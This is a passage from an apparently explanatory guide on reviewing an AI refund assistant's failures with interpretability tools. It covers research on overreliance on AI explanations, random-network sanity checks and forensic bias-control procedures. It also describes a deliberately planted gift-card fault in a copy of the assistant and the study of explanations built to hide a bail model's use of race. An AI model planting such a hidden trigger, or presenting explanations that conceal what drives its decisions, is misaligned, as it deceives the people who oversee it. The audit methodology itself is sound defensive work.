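Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, found a similar pattern with six radiologists judging whether lung nodules were malignant. The model was wrong in half of the 36 cases they saw. When it was right, the radiologists did better with more explanation. When it was wrong, those who saw the fullest explanation did worse than those who saw only the prediction, and their confidence in the model tended to rise as the explanation grew. Six people are too few to draw firm conclusions, and the researchers note that radiologists don't usually judge a nodule from a single flat image, which may have made them easier to sway.

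Both results agree with Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021). *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, which later researchers tend to cite on this point, had participants classify texts with the key words highlighted or answer questions with written justifications. Gallée and colleagues summarise the finding as explanations improving people's performance when the system was right and reducing it when the system was wrong. Lukassen and colleagues add that the explanations increased acceptance of wrong recommendations without improving how well the human and the AI performed together.

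### Language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues ran the cleanest placebo comparison, but their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 60 weeks, the readers saw a model's forecast of a household's electricity use, the data behind it, the SHAP scores and the model's general accuracy. They also saw either a written explanation of that week's forecast or one written for a different week. They then estimated the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

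| Written explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this week | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For a different week (placebo) | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are no bigger than chance would produce. The real explanation had a clear effect on confidence (p = .002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect), and the placebo had a marginal one (p = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, drives the increase, but their numbers support this only weakly. They found no significant difference between the real explanation and the placebo (p = .12), which does not show that the two are equal. The gain is also only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and it was not stable across experiments. Their earlier experiment compared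 real explanations with none on the same task and found 3.92 against 3.81 (p = .62).

Another of their experiments had a larger effect. They corrupted the input data so that winter weeks looked like summer and vice versa, and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers caught 30% of the corrupted cases without a written explanation and 15% with one. The explanations were faithful to the SHAP scores, which were computed from the corrupted data, and made everything look normal. An outdated policy document could have the same effect in the refund case, since an accurate account of the assistant following the old rules would sound sensible.

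Lukassen and colleagues think the gap could be larger with people, but they have no evidence on that. Their results apply most directly to organisations that use a language model to read interpretability outputs for their investigators.

### Studies that found no effect

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people descriptions of real individuals and asked them to predict either income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an if-then rule explaining it. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

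In a study by Alufaisan and colleagues, people who saw explanations followed the AI no more often, and were no more confident, than people who saw only its predictions. The predictions alone made people slightly more confident than having no AI. The researchers point out that without the prediction-only group, they would have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions.

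*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) had 124 participants judge the political leaning of news articles and rate their confidence before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Confidence increased whether or not the label agreed with the reference label for the publisher. But the label and explanation appeared together, so the increase could have come from either one, or from thinking about the article a second time. The study's better evidence about explanations is that participants who saw detailed ones had about three times the odds of changing their answer as those who saw brief ones.

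In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied 208 people who assessed claims, such as one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and it was right on half of the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

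They used wrong verdicts 39.5%, 32.1% and 35.5% of the time respectively, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance, confidence or trust. Across all groups, people used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, well above any in the *HIVE* table.

The control group in this study saw the verdict repeated where the explanation would be, which is a placebo by the definition used here. If the mere presence of text reassures people, the control group would have been reassured too, and the comparison could not have detected the effect. So Warren and colleagues' result counts against the idea that the content of an explanation causes overreliance, but gives little evidence about whether having any explanation does.

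### Why the results differ

The results most likely differ because only some readers could check the answer without relying on the explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants could see the whole description of the person, and most of those whose strategies the researchers could classify said they mainly used the data. Warren and colleagues put two source documents one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants in *HIVE* had only unnamed birds and the explanations. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier work in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they had little prior knowledge.

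The clinicians don't fit this account, because they relied too much on the text even though they could see the X-ray and had training in reading it. But an X-ray, unlike a document in plain English, is hard to read for somebody who isn't a radiologist. Perhaps seeing the evidence helps only readers who can also judge it unaided.

Feedback may matter as well. Participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' study found out after every decision whether they were right, so they could learn how far to trust the AI. Investigators usually get no such feedback, or get it months later when the same failure happens again.

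Some of the split could also come from differences in measurement. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per group, a size chosen to detect medium effects, so an increase of a tenth of a point in confidence would be hard to detect. A study may also find that people move towards the AI's answer while reporting no more trust in it. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) had hundreds of people answer, see the AI's recommendation, and answer again. Their answers shifted further when there was an explanation, but not necessarily further when the explanation was good. None of these studies varied checkability, expertise and feedback against one another, so all of this remains a guess.

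An incident review resembles both kinds of study. Nobody on the refund team can see inside the assistant to check whether the "calming an upset person" feature did anything, so they are in roughly the same position as the people looking at unnamed birds. But like Warren and colleagues' participants, they have records to check, in this case the retrieval logs and policy documents. The team should therefore keep those records open next to the interpretability output and make sure people read them. In that study, 83% of the group without real explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them. The explanations replaced some of the checking, which did no measurable harm there because most people still looked at something.

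### Comparing the output with one from a random network

Investigators can also test the tool without involving readers. The simplest check is to copy the model, replace the copy's trained weights with random numbers, and run the tool on both models with the same input. If the two outputs look alike, the original output does not depend on anything the model learned, so it can't explain why the model failed.

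In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested gradient methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the model's weights, and some saliency maps (heat maps over an image) still looked plausible. This could happen if a method mostly traces the outlines of objects. Such a method will draw a neat bird whichever model it is supposed to explain, and people who see the bird highlighted will think the model relied on it.

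*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should do the same for every kind of interpretability finding. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one location in 20 will seem to respond by chance.

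The paper includes a similar demonstration with a version of the language model BERT whose weights were entirely random. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, also did better than guessing. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to correct for, because a random network still passes on information about which words were in the sentence, and a probe can learn from those words alone that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

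So the right comparison for a finding is often a random network, and beating chance is not enough. Suppose the refund team trains a probe on the assistant's activations, and it separates forbidden refunds from correctly handled requests 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then repeat the whole procedure on 19 randomised copies, and on six of them the probe reaches 80% or more. A simple test gives

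p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies) = 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35

A result this good would not be unusual for a network that had learned nothing. With 19 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, reached only if the real model beats all of them.

A model with fully random weights is a crude comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists subtler ones, such as randomising only some layers or using a copy of the model from partway through training. Each rules out a different explanation for the finding. All of them require access to the weights, which a retailer that rents its model from another company probably won't have.

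The paper calls the random-network comparison a low bar. The comparison removes findings that the method would produce for any network, but it does not help investigators choose between explanations that all fit the real network. For example, upset customers and an outdated document would both leave traces in the real assistant's activations that no random copy would show. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that feature labels raise further difficulties.

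### Mixing random outputs into a reader test

A tool can pass these checks while the people who use it still cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones. An organisation can measure this by giving investigators a mixture of correct and random outputs and counting how many of each they find convincing:

1. Collect 20 outputs known to be correct. The copy of the assistant that approves any request mentioning a gift card is one source. An output counts as correct if it points to the words "gift card" and removing those words reverses the decision.
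2. Make 20 random outputs in the same format. For charts and heat maps, run the tool on a copy with random weights or shuffle the scores among the words. For written explanations, attach to each conversation an explanation of another one, as Lukassen and colleagues did, because text generated from a random network may be obvious gibberish.
3. Shuffle all 40, and remove file names or anything else that would give them away. Tell investigators that the set may contain faulty outputs, but not how many.
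4. Ask each investigator, working alone and with roughly the time and records she would have in a review, whether each output convinces her that it describes what the assistant did.
5. Work out the proportion of correct outputs and the proportion of random outputs that she accepted.
6. Show her the results. In *HIVE*, people's ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 once they saw their scores.

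Somebody other than the investigators should prepare the set and keep it well away from the files of any real case.

Suppose an investigator finds 18 of the 20 correct outputs convincing, and 15 of the 20 random ones. The likelihood ratio is

(18 ÷ 20) ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2

If she thinks beforehand that an output has a 50% chance of being correct, her prior odds are 1 to 1. Finding the output convincing should raise the odds to 1.2 to 1, which is a belief of only 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%. If she had accepted only 4 of the 20 random outputs, the ratio would be 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5, and her belief should rise to about 82%. A test made up only of correct outputs would not distinguish these two cases, because she accepts 90% of the correct outputs in both.

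The first version of this investigator rejects 10% of correct outputs and 25% of random ones. The ratio for a rejection is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, which should lower a 50% belief that the output is correct to about 29%. Her rejection moves the belief much further than her approval does, so a team with readers like this should take a single rejection seriously and give little weight to unanimous approval.

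These beliefs concern whether the output correctly describes the model. Whether the thing it describes caused the forbidden refunds is a separate question with its own likelihood ratio. The test is also likely to overstate people's accuracy, because outputs from a deliberately planted fault are probably cleaner than those in a real review, and random outputs are probably easier to reject than ones that are nearly right. None of these researchers tested whether giving investigators their own ratios made their conclusions more accurate.

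### The uncertainty that 20 cases leave

Twenty outputs of each kind give only a rough estimate. If she accepts 15 of 20 random outputs, the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. For the ratio, the usual approximation works with its natural logarithm, which has a standard error of

√(1/18 − 1/20 + 1/15 − 1/20) ≈ 0.149

Exponentiating ln 1.2 ± 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.61. The same calculation for the better reader gives a much higher but much wider interval.

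| Random outputs accepted | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval | A 50% belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1.2 | 0.90 to 1.61 | 55% (47% to 62%) |
| 4 of 20 | 4.5 | 1.85 to 10.9 | 82% (65% to 92%) |

The first interval includes 1, so her approval may carry no information. The second excludes 1, and the two readers clearly differ, but 40 outputs can't establish much more than that. With 100 outputs of each kind and the same acceptance rates, the first interval would narrow to between 1.05 and 1.37. Few organisations will want their investigators to review 200 outputs to learn that a belief should rise to between 51% and 58%.

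Pooling the answers of several investigators takes less effort, but five people judging the same 40 outputs provide less information than 200 independent judgments would, because all five may well accept the same random chart. Pooling also hides differences between people, which were large in *HIVE*. When participants judged wrong bird predictions with GradCAM maps, their mean accuracy was 32.8%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. A team's average could look respectable even if the person who writes the finding accepts nearly every explanation.

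## Controlling what investigators know and when they learn it

In a real review, unlike in a reader test on prepared cases, the investigator will probably have heard the team lead's theory, read some complaints and perhaps seen news coverage before she opens the tool. Facts she does not need for the task can still change how she judges the evidence, an effect called contextual bias. Forensic scientists have studied it for decades and developed procedures against it that an incident review can borrow with some adjustments.

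### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a copy to the FBI. A search of the FBI's database listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible source, and senior examiners wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that the print was his. Spanish police matched it to another man, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

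*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) identifies several ways bias could have entered the Mayfield identification. The examiners compared the crime-scene print side by side with Mayfield's without first analysing each print alone. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this probably encouraged "backwards" reasoning, in which features of Mayfield's print guided what the examiners found in the crime-scene print. The colleagues who verified the result knew what the first examiner had decided. According to the paper, the examiners also knew Mayfield was on an FBI watch list.

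The inspector general's 2006 report gave Mayfield's background a narrower role. The examiners had made the identification before they learned about him, but his Muslim faith and his legal work for a convicted terrorist probably made them slower to reconsider when the Spanish police objected. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) notes that the two prints were also unusually similar. So contextual information can make people less willing to correct a mistake even when it didn't cause the mistake.

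### Changing the story around the same evidence

Two small experiments from 2006 tested whether context alone could change an expert's judgment. In one, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in real casework years earlier. They told the experts it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

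In the other experiment, Dror and Charlton had six experts each re-examine eight pairs from their own past work. Some pairs came with a suggestive fact, such as a suspect's alibi, and others came with none, as a control. The experts changed 6 of their 48 judgments.

Researchers have since found similar effects with bloodstains, DNA mixtures, skeletal remains and digital evidence. An experiment on face recognition is closer to using interpretability tools, because some of the misleading information came from software. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a criminal's face with three faces that a computer search had supposedly found. The researchers assigned the candidates' criminal histories and the software's similarity scores at random. Participants thought a candidate looked more like the criminal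 if he had supposedly committed similar crimes or had a high score. Although all the candidates were presumably innocent, 57% of participants identified one as the criminal in the task with histories, and 74% in the task with scores. A ranked feature list also puts a number beside each candidate, and readers may find the top feature more convincing because it is at the top.

### Disagreement about the size of the effect

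In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) urged every forensic DNA laboratory to guard against this bias, and a public dispute over its size followed. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed that the danger was real but replied that nobody knew how often such bias occurred. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner with Canada's border agency, then read the studies cited by Krane and colleagues. Several had tested only students, and one of these, with 48 forensic science students, found no effect of context. A study of 180 mental health experts who assessed insanity pleas found no significant bias. The two fingerprint experiments had only five and six participants, all experts, and nearly all the decisions they changed moved away from a match.

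Krane and colleagues replied that the six experts had abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. They considered even one false match in 48 judgments, about 2%, enough to justify a precaution. They also argued that the pressure in real casework favours a match, because police mostly submit evidence they expect to be incriminating. In a study of four laboratories, more than 90% of results on average linked a suspect to the crime scene or the victim.

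Neither side could say how much of the change was due to context. In the six-expert experiment, 6 of 48 judgments changed (12.5%), including those on control pairs. In a separate study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice contradicted themselves 10% of the time without any misleading story, so most of the changes in the six-expert experiment could be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency is a much less likely explanation for the five-expert result. If each expert had a 10% chance of changing his mind anyway, four or more of the five would do so only about once in 2,200 tries. But the researchers had given them a very strong hint by telling them that the FBI had already got this pair wrong.

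In a 1984 handwriting study, Miller gave 12 trained examiners three forged cheques. Six of them also received suggestive case information and one suspect's handwriting, and four of these wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no such information, and all six correctly cleared all three. The improvement could have come from removing the information or from adding suspects, because Miller changed both at once.

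The evidence shows fairly clearly that context can change experts' judgments. How often it does so in everyday casework remains unknown.

### Accident investigators

Accident investigation resembles an AI incident review more closely than fingerprint work does, because the investigator has to explain a failure. In 2013, MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay had undergraduates and professional investigators work through a simulated industrial accident. Learning the past safety record of the worker or of a piece of equipment biased their judgments of the cause. Participants also tended to blame the person. The professionals made more sophisticated decisions than the students, but both groups were biased.

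A deployed AI system also has a reputation. If the refund assistant apologised too much last year, everyone on the team will remember. That gives them some reason to suspect it still does, but it doesn't show what happened in these 40 conversations.

Teaching participants about tunnel vision reduced the bias in the accident study. But Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that awareness does not stop bias, that experience can increase it, and that trying hard to suppress it can backfire. The accident study suggests that a short lesson is worth giving, but relying on one would be unwise when a team can keep the biasing information from the reader.

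### The case manager

The simplest arrangement is the case manager model, which uses two people. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019), a summary from a US forensic research centre, describes how it works. A case manager knows everything about the case, and each examiner receives only what her task requires. A fingerprint examiner needs the prints, for instance, but not the suspect's criminal record. Yet Dror reports that more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examinations include the suspect's criminal history.

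The case manager also speaks to the police, so that the examiner doesn't pick up hints in conversation. Krane and colleagues warned that managers could still leak information by accident, and suggested a formal barrier between the two jobs.

### Sequential unmasking

A case manager can remove irrelevant facts, but some relevant facts are biasing too. A DNA analyst cannot decide whether a suspect left a sample without eventually seeing the suspect's DNA profile. If she sees it first, though, she may read an ambiguous result in a way that fits. Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking to deal with this problem. The case manager releases information in a fixed order, and the analyst records each judgment before the next release. For DNA, the steps are:

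1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. She lists the genetic variants in it, estimates how many people contributed, and considers whether the test could have missed anything.
2. She writes down which variants would include or exclude any person as a contributor.
3. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and records the variants again.
4. She calculates how common people who fit the remaining profile are in the population.
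5. She sees the suspect's profile and checks it against what she wrote.

By the last step, she has committed herself to what would count as a match, so the suspect's profile can't influence that definition.

Sequential unmasking differs from blinding, which means keeping information from the person who makes a judgment, though the two are often confused. Krane and colleagues, who developed sequential unmasking, did not want examiners to be blind to information that would help them get reliable results. For example, the material on which a stain was found may determine how to extract the DNA. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, explain that case managers prevent exposure to irrelevant information, whereas sequential unmasking delays exposure to relevant but biasing information until the examiner needs it.

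If a team only delays gossip about the incident, the investigator reading the outputs will still be exposed to it later. Permanently withholding a relevant log to keep that investigator blind, however, throws away evidence.

### Limits on revising a judgment

The 2008 procedure allowed examiners to change an earlier judgment freely after seeing the reference sample, as long as they documented the change. Dror and colleagues thought this was too loose, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They also didn't want to forbid changes, since a reference sample can alert an examiner to a genuine oversight. Their 2015 version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, requires examiners to work from the evidence to the suspect and limits what they may revise afterwards. They suggested several possible limits:

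- a maximum number of changes, set as a proportion of the whole analysis;
- permission to add to the first analysis but not delete from it;
- restrictions that depend on how confident the examiner was at first.

Under the last option, the examiner rates her confidence in each judgment before seeing the reference. She can easily justify revising a judgment she had marked as doubtful. If she reverses one she had marked as certain, a colleague should review it blind, or the laboratory could prohibit such reversals. If her first analysis contains many doubtful judgments, several examiners can analyse the evidence separately and then agree on a reading before anyone sees the reference.

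Dror and colleagues proposed these limits but did not test them. They cited an FBI study in which an erroneous identification involved substantial revisions made after the examiner saw the reference prints.

### Rating each piece of information

Matching a print to a suspect has a natural order. Many other investigations don't, so Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to any kind of forensic decision. They order information by three criteria:

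- Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

The examiner starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these three criteria into a worksheet. For each item, the user writes down what it is and where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and describes how to limit its influence. Higher ratings mean the item is more biasing, more subjective or less relevant. Each laboratory can set its own cut-off, above which an item never reaches the examiner.

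They suggest ratings based on published experiments. For example, they give another examiner's opinion on the same evidence 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance. They also discuss the Mayfield case, where the computer's ranking of possible matches was biasing but the examiners needed the candidates. They propose having a second person run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner compares them in random order, records her judgment, and only then sees the rankings. If she changes her mind, she has to explain why.

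### Whether sequencing works

In the only two direct tests discussed here, controlling when people received information did not protect their final judgment from bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, had 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, assess the risk that a fictional sex offender would reoffend. Participants scored him with a standard risk scale, learned that the correct score was below average, and decided whether to follow it in their own assessment. Some also received irrelevant facts that made him seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

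| When participants received the irrelevant facts | Participants | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% |
| After using the scale | 103 | 72% |
| Before using the scale | 99 | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. The data were about 7.5 times more probable if sequencing made no difference than if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, so the evidence against a benefit from sequencing is not decisive.

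Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the test misrepresented the method, because under LSU-E the participants should never have seen the irrelevant facts. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so they often use irrelevant ones. They accepted that future studies should test real experts and the whole procedure, including the documentation of changes. The objection is a fair defence of LSU-E, but it implies that delaying irrelevant information isn't enough.

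The preprint *Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 467 people scored a victim's statement on four fixed criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Contextual information did not affect the scores, but it strongly biased the final judgment, whether participants received it before or after scoring. Bias entered when people combined the scores with everything else they knew. An incident review should therefore keep an investigator's first written reading as a separate entry in the report, so that a later overall impression can't replace it.

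Both experiments concerned judgments about people's character, which most readers feel strongly about. Readers might feel less strongly about a page of features. Neither experiment tested professional examiners working with fingerprints or DNA, the fields where the method began.

There is little information on the cost of sequential unmasking. Krane and colleagues claimed that it costs virtually nothing but gave no figures, and it needs a second qualified person and more paperwork. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used it, but few had published accounts of how they did so. Dror reports that the FBI adopted a linear approach after the Mayfield error.

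### An order of release for the refund incident

In the refund case, a colleague of the investigator acts as case manager and fills in the worksheet:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval logs and system prompt history | 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
| Conversation transcripts | 2 | 3 | 1 | Second |
| Feature list | 4 | 4 | 3 | Third |
| Customer complaints | 4 | 4 | 4 | Only relevant facts, after the investigator records her reading |
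| Team lead's theory | 4 | 4 | 5 | After she signs her conclusion |
| Press coverage | 5 | 4 | 5 | Never |

Some of these ratings come from the tables by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, using the closest forensic equivalents. The feature list gets their ratings for the output of a fingerprint database, and the team lead's theory gets their ratings for an explicit suggestion about the conclusion. They rate the crime-scene sample at 1, 3 and 1. The transcripts get a slightly higher biasing power than the sample because they are full of angry customers, and nobody can remove the anger without removing evidence. The ratings for the logs and the press coverage are judgment calls. Other teams could reasonably choose different numbers, but the logs should almost certainly come before the theory.

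The review then goes as follows:

1. The team lead writes down her theory and gives it to the case manager, along with any predictions about what the tool will show.
2. The investigator reads the logs. She records which documents the assistant opened and which system prompt was active, with a confidence rating for each statement.
3. She reads the transcripts and adds to her notes.
4. The case manager prepares the feature lists. He hides the automatic labels, shuffles the features so that she can't see their ranking, and mixes lists from the 40 forbidden refunds with lists from 40 requests that the assistant handled correctly.
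5. She records which features seem to separate the conversations into groups, and how confident she is. The case manager then reveals the groups and the rankings. She may add to her notes but not delete anything, and a colleague reviews any reversal of a high-confidence statement.
6. The case manager gives her any relevant facts from the complaints. For instance, several customers may say that the assistant promised a 60-day return period, which could point to the outdated policy.
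7. She signs her conclusion, reads the team lead's theory, and writes a dated note if it changes her mind.

Mixing the feature lists follows the idea of an evidence lineup, in which an examiner compares a crime-scene sample with several people's samples instead of only the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of a lineup at 2 and that of a single suspect at 4, because examiners are more cautious about declaring a match when they use a lineup. In the refund case, the lineup would also show whether the calming feature is just as active when the assistant correctly refuses.

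This order has a serious drawback, because the investigator's reading of the features is no longer separate evidence once she has seen the logs. If the logs point to the outdated document, she may well interpret an ambiguous feature as being about dates. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give their highest ratings for biasing power and irrelevance to an examiner's access to other evidence outside the task. A team with enough people should therefore give the logs to one investigator and the feature lists to another, and let the case manager combine their written conclusions. A lone investigator should read both in the order above and treat her reading of the features as weak support at most.

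### Where the comparison with forensic science fails

A fingerprint examiner is given a print, but an investigator using a sparse autoencoder has to choose which conversations to examine, which point in each one, which layer of the model, and which of perhaps tens of thousands of features. She can't choose sensibly without knowing what went wrong. The case manager could choose for her, as Krane and colleagues suggested for DNA tests, but then his bias affects the choice. If he suspects the assistant's tone, he may pick the moment when it apologises over the moment when it retrieves the policy. A fixed rule reduces this problem. For example, he could always choose the last point before the assistant approves the refund and the 50 features with the largest estimated effect. The rule may still miss the important moment, but not because of anyone's theory about what went wrong.

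Withholding context can also damage an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer's *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (2021) discusses the case of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the video of the arrest before the autopsy, saying that he wanted to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation and that nobody should hide them. Dror and Kukucka had used the same case to show that unmasking information in sequence could impede an investigation. In the refund case, hiding the fact that the retailer changed its policy last month would be a similar mistake, because an investigator who didn't know this could see a feature about deadlines and have no reason to think it mattered.

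AI reviews are also closer to forensic psychology than to fingerprinting, because they have no accepted list of relevant facts. The ratings in the worksheet therefore depend on the rater's judgment, and a case manager who likes the team lead's theory can rate that theory as relevant. If two people rated the items separately, their disagreements would at least be visible.

Small teams have the most obvious difficulty. A retailer may have three people who understand the assistant, all of whom have followed the incident in the same group chat. The retailer could borrow someone from another department to act as case manager, since releasing files in order requires less technical knowledge than reading them. A lone investigator can fill in the worksheet herself, but she has to read the material to rate it, and she can't unlearn what she has read. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management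 in Forensic Decisions* (2025) claims that the method works at any point in an examiner's workflow, but offers no evidence. For a lone investigator, the main benefit is probably a record of what she knew when she made each judgment, which lets later readers discount the judgment accordingly.

### Why agreement between two readers can mean little

Organisations often seek reassurance by having a second person confirm the first reader's conclusion. In a blind re-examination, the second reader receives the same evidence in the same order but does not know what the first reader concluded or what anyone suspects. The case manager should send her a mixture of cases in which the first reading was confident, doubtful or negative, because if she receives only the striking ones, she can guess the first reader's conclusion from the request.

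Without blinding, the second reader may repeat the first one's mistake for the same reasons. Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

A simple calculation shows how much difference shared context can make. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the theory finds that the output supports it 60% of the time if the theory is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Now suppose that the team lead briefs the readers beforehand. In half of all reviews her briefing persuades everyone, whatever the output shows, and in the other half the readers judge independently as if they had heard nothing. With invented numbers like these, the results are:

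| Who supports the theory | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind reader | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Two blind readers | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9.0 | 90% |
| One briefed reader | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Two briefed readers | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.31 | 57% |

If the theory is true, the probability that two briefed readers both accept it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.68. Adding the second briefed reader slightly lowers the likelihood ratio, because the briefing accounts for most of the agreement. But a briefed reader who rejects the theory provides as much evidence as a blind reader who does. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 in both cases, because the briefing in this example never causes a rejection.

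Even the 9.0 for two blind readers is optimistic, because a misleading output may mislead both of them.

Shared context also causes people to count the same evidence twice. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) describes an examiner who knows that DNA from a bite mark matches the suspect and then judges whether the mark matches too. If she declares a match, the jury counts the DNA once directly and again through her opinion. The refund team would make the same error if the investigator read the feature list in light of the team lead's theory and the team lead then cited that reading as independent support.

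According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023), William Thompson used a mathematical model to test the argument that background information makes examiners more accurate. He found that irrelevant information which lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Background information can still be useful to the team. If the assistant has a long history of giving way to upset customers, that is a good reason to start with higher prior odds for the team lead's theory. The case manager should count that history once, in the prior odds, and keep it from the people who read the output.

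## Recording expectations before opening the output

A case manager can keep the team lead's theory from the investigator who reads the output, but the lead still holds that theory and, in a small team, may be the one who opens the tool. Several experiments have tested how expectations affect the way people read explanations, and most found that people trust an explanation more, or feel more confident, when it matches what they expected. One remedy, which physicists and medical researchers already use, is to write down the expectations before opening the output, along with what would count against them.

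### Explanations that leave out what readers object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should inform a bail decision. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and failures to appear. They also produced three explanations of the model, each a short set of if-then rules that matched its predictions in 97 to 99% of cases.

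Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
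| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the 9.1% is probably one person, and the gap between 70% and 88% is one or two people. The gap between the rows with race and gender and the rows without them is far too big to come down to one or two people.

An explanation can leave out race and still predict the model's outputs almost perfectly if other inputs carry the same information. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, the model can use one and the explanation the other, and their predictions will never differ. The researchers had told the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender trusted the model anyway.

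Refusing to deploy a model that uses race was sound. The mistake was to assume that a feature missing from the explanation was also missing from the model. The team lead could make the same mistake by ruling out the policy documents because the refund tool's feature list doesn't mention them. Strictly speaking, the study shows overtrust guided by expectations, because the students had said what a model should use, but nobody asked what they thought this one used.

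Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

### Job counsellors and familiar causes

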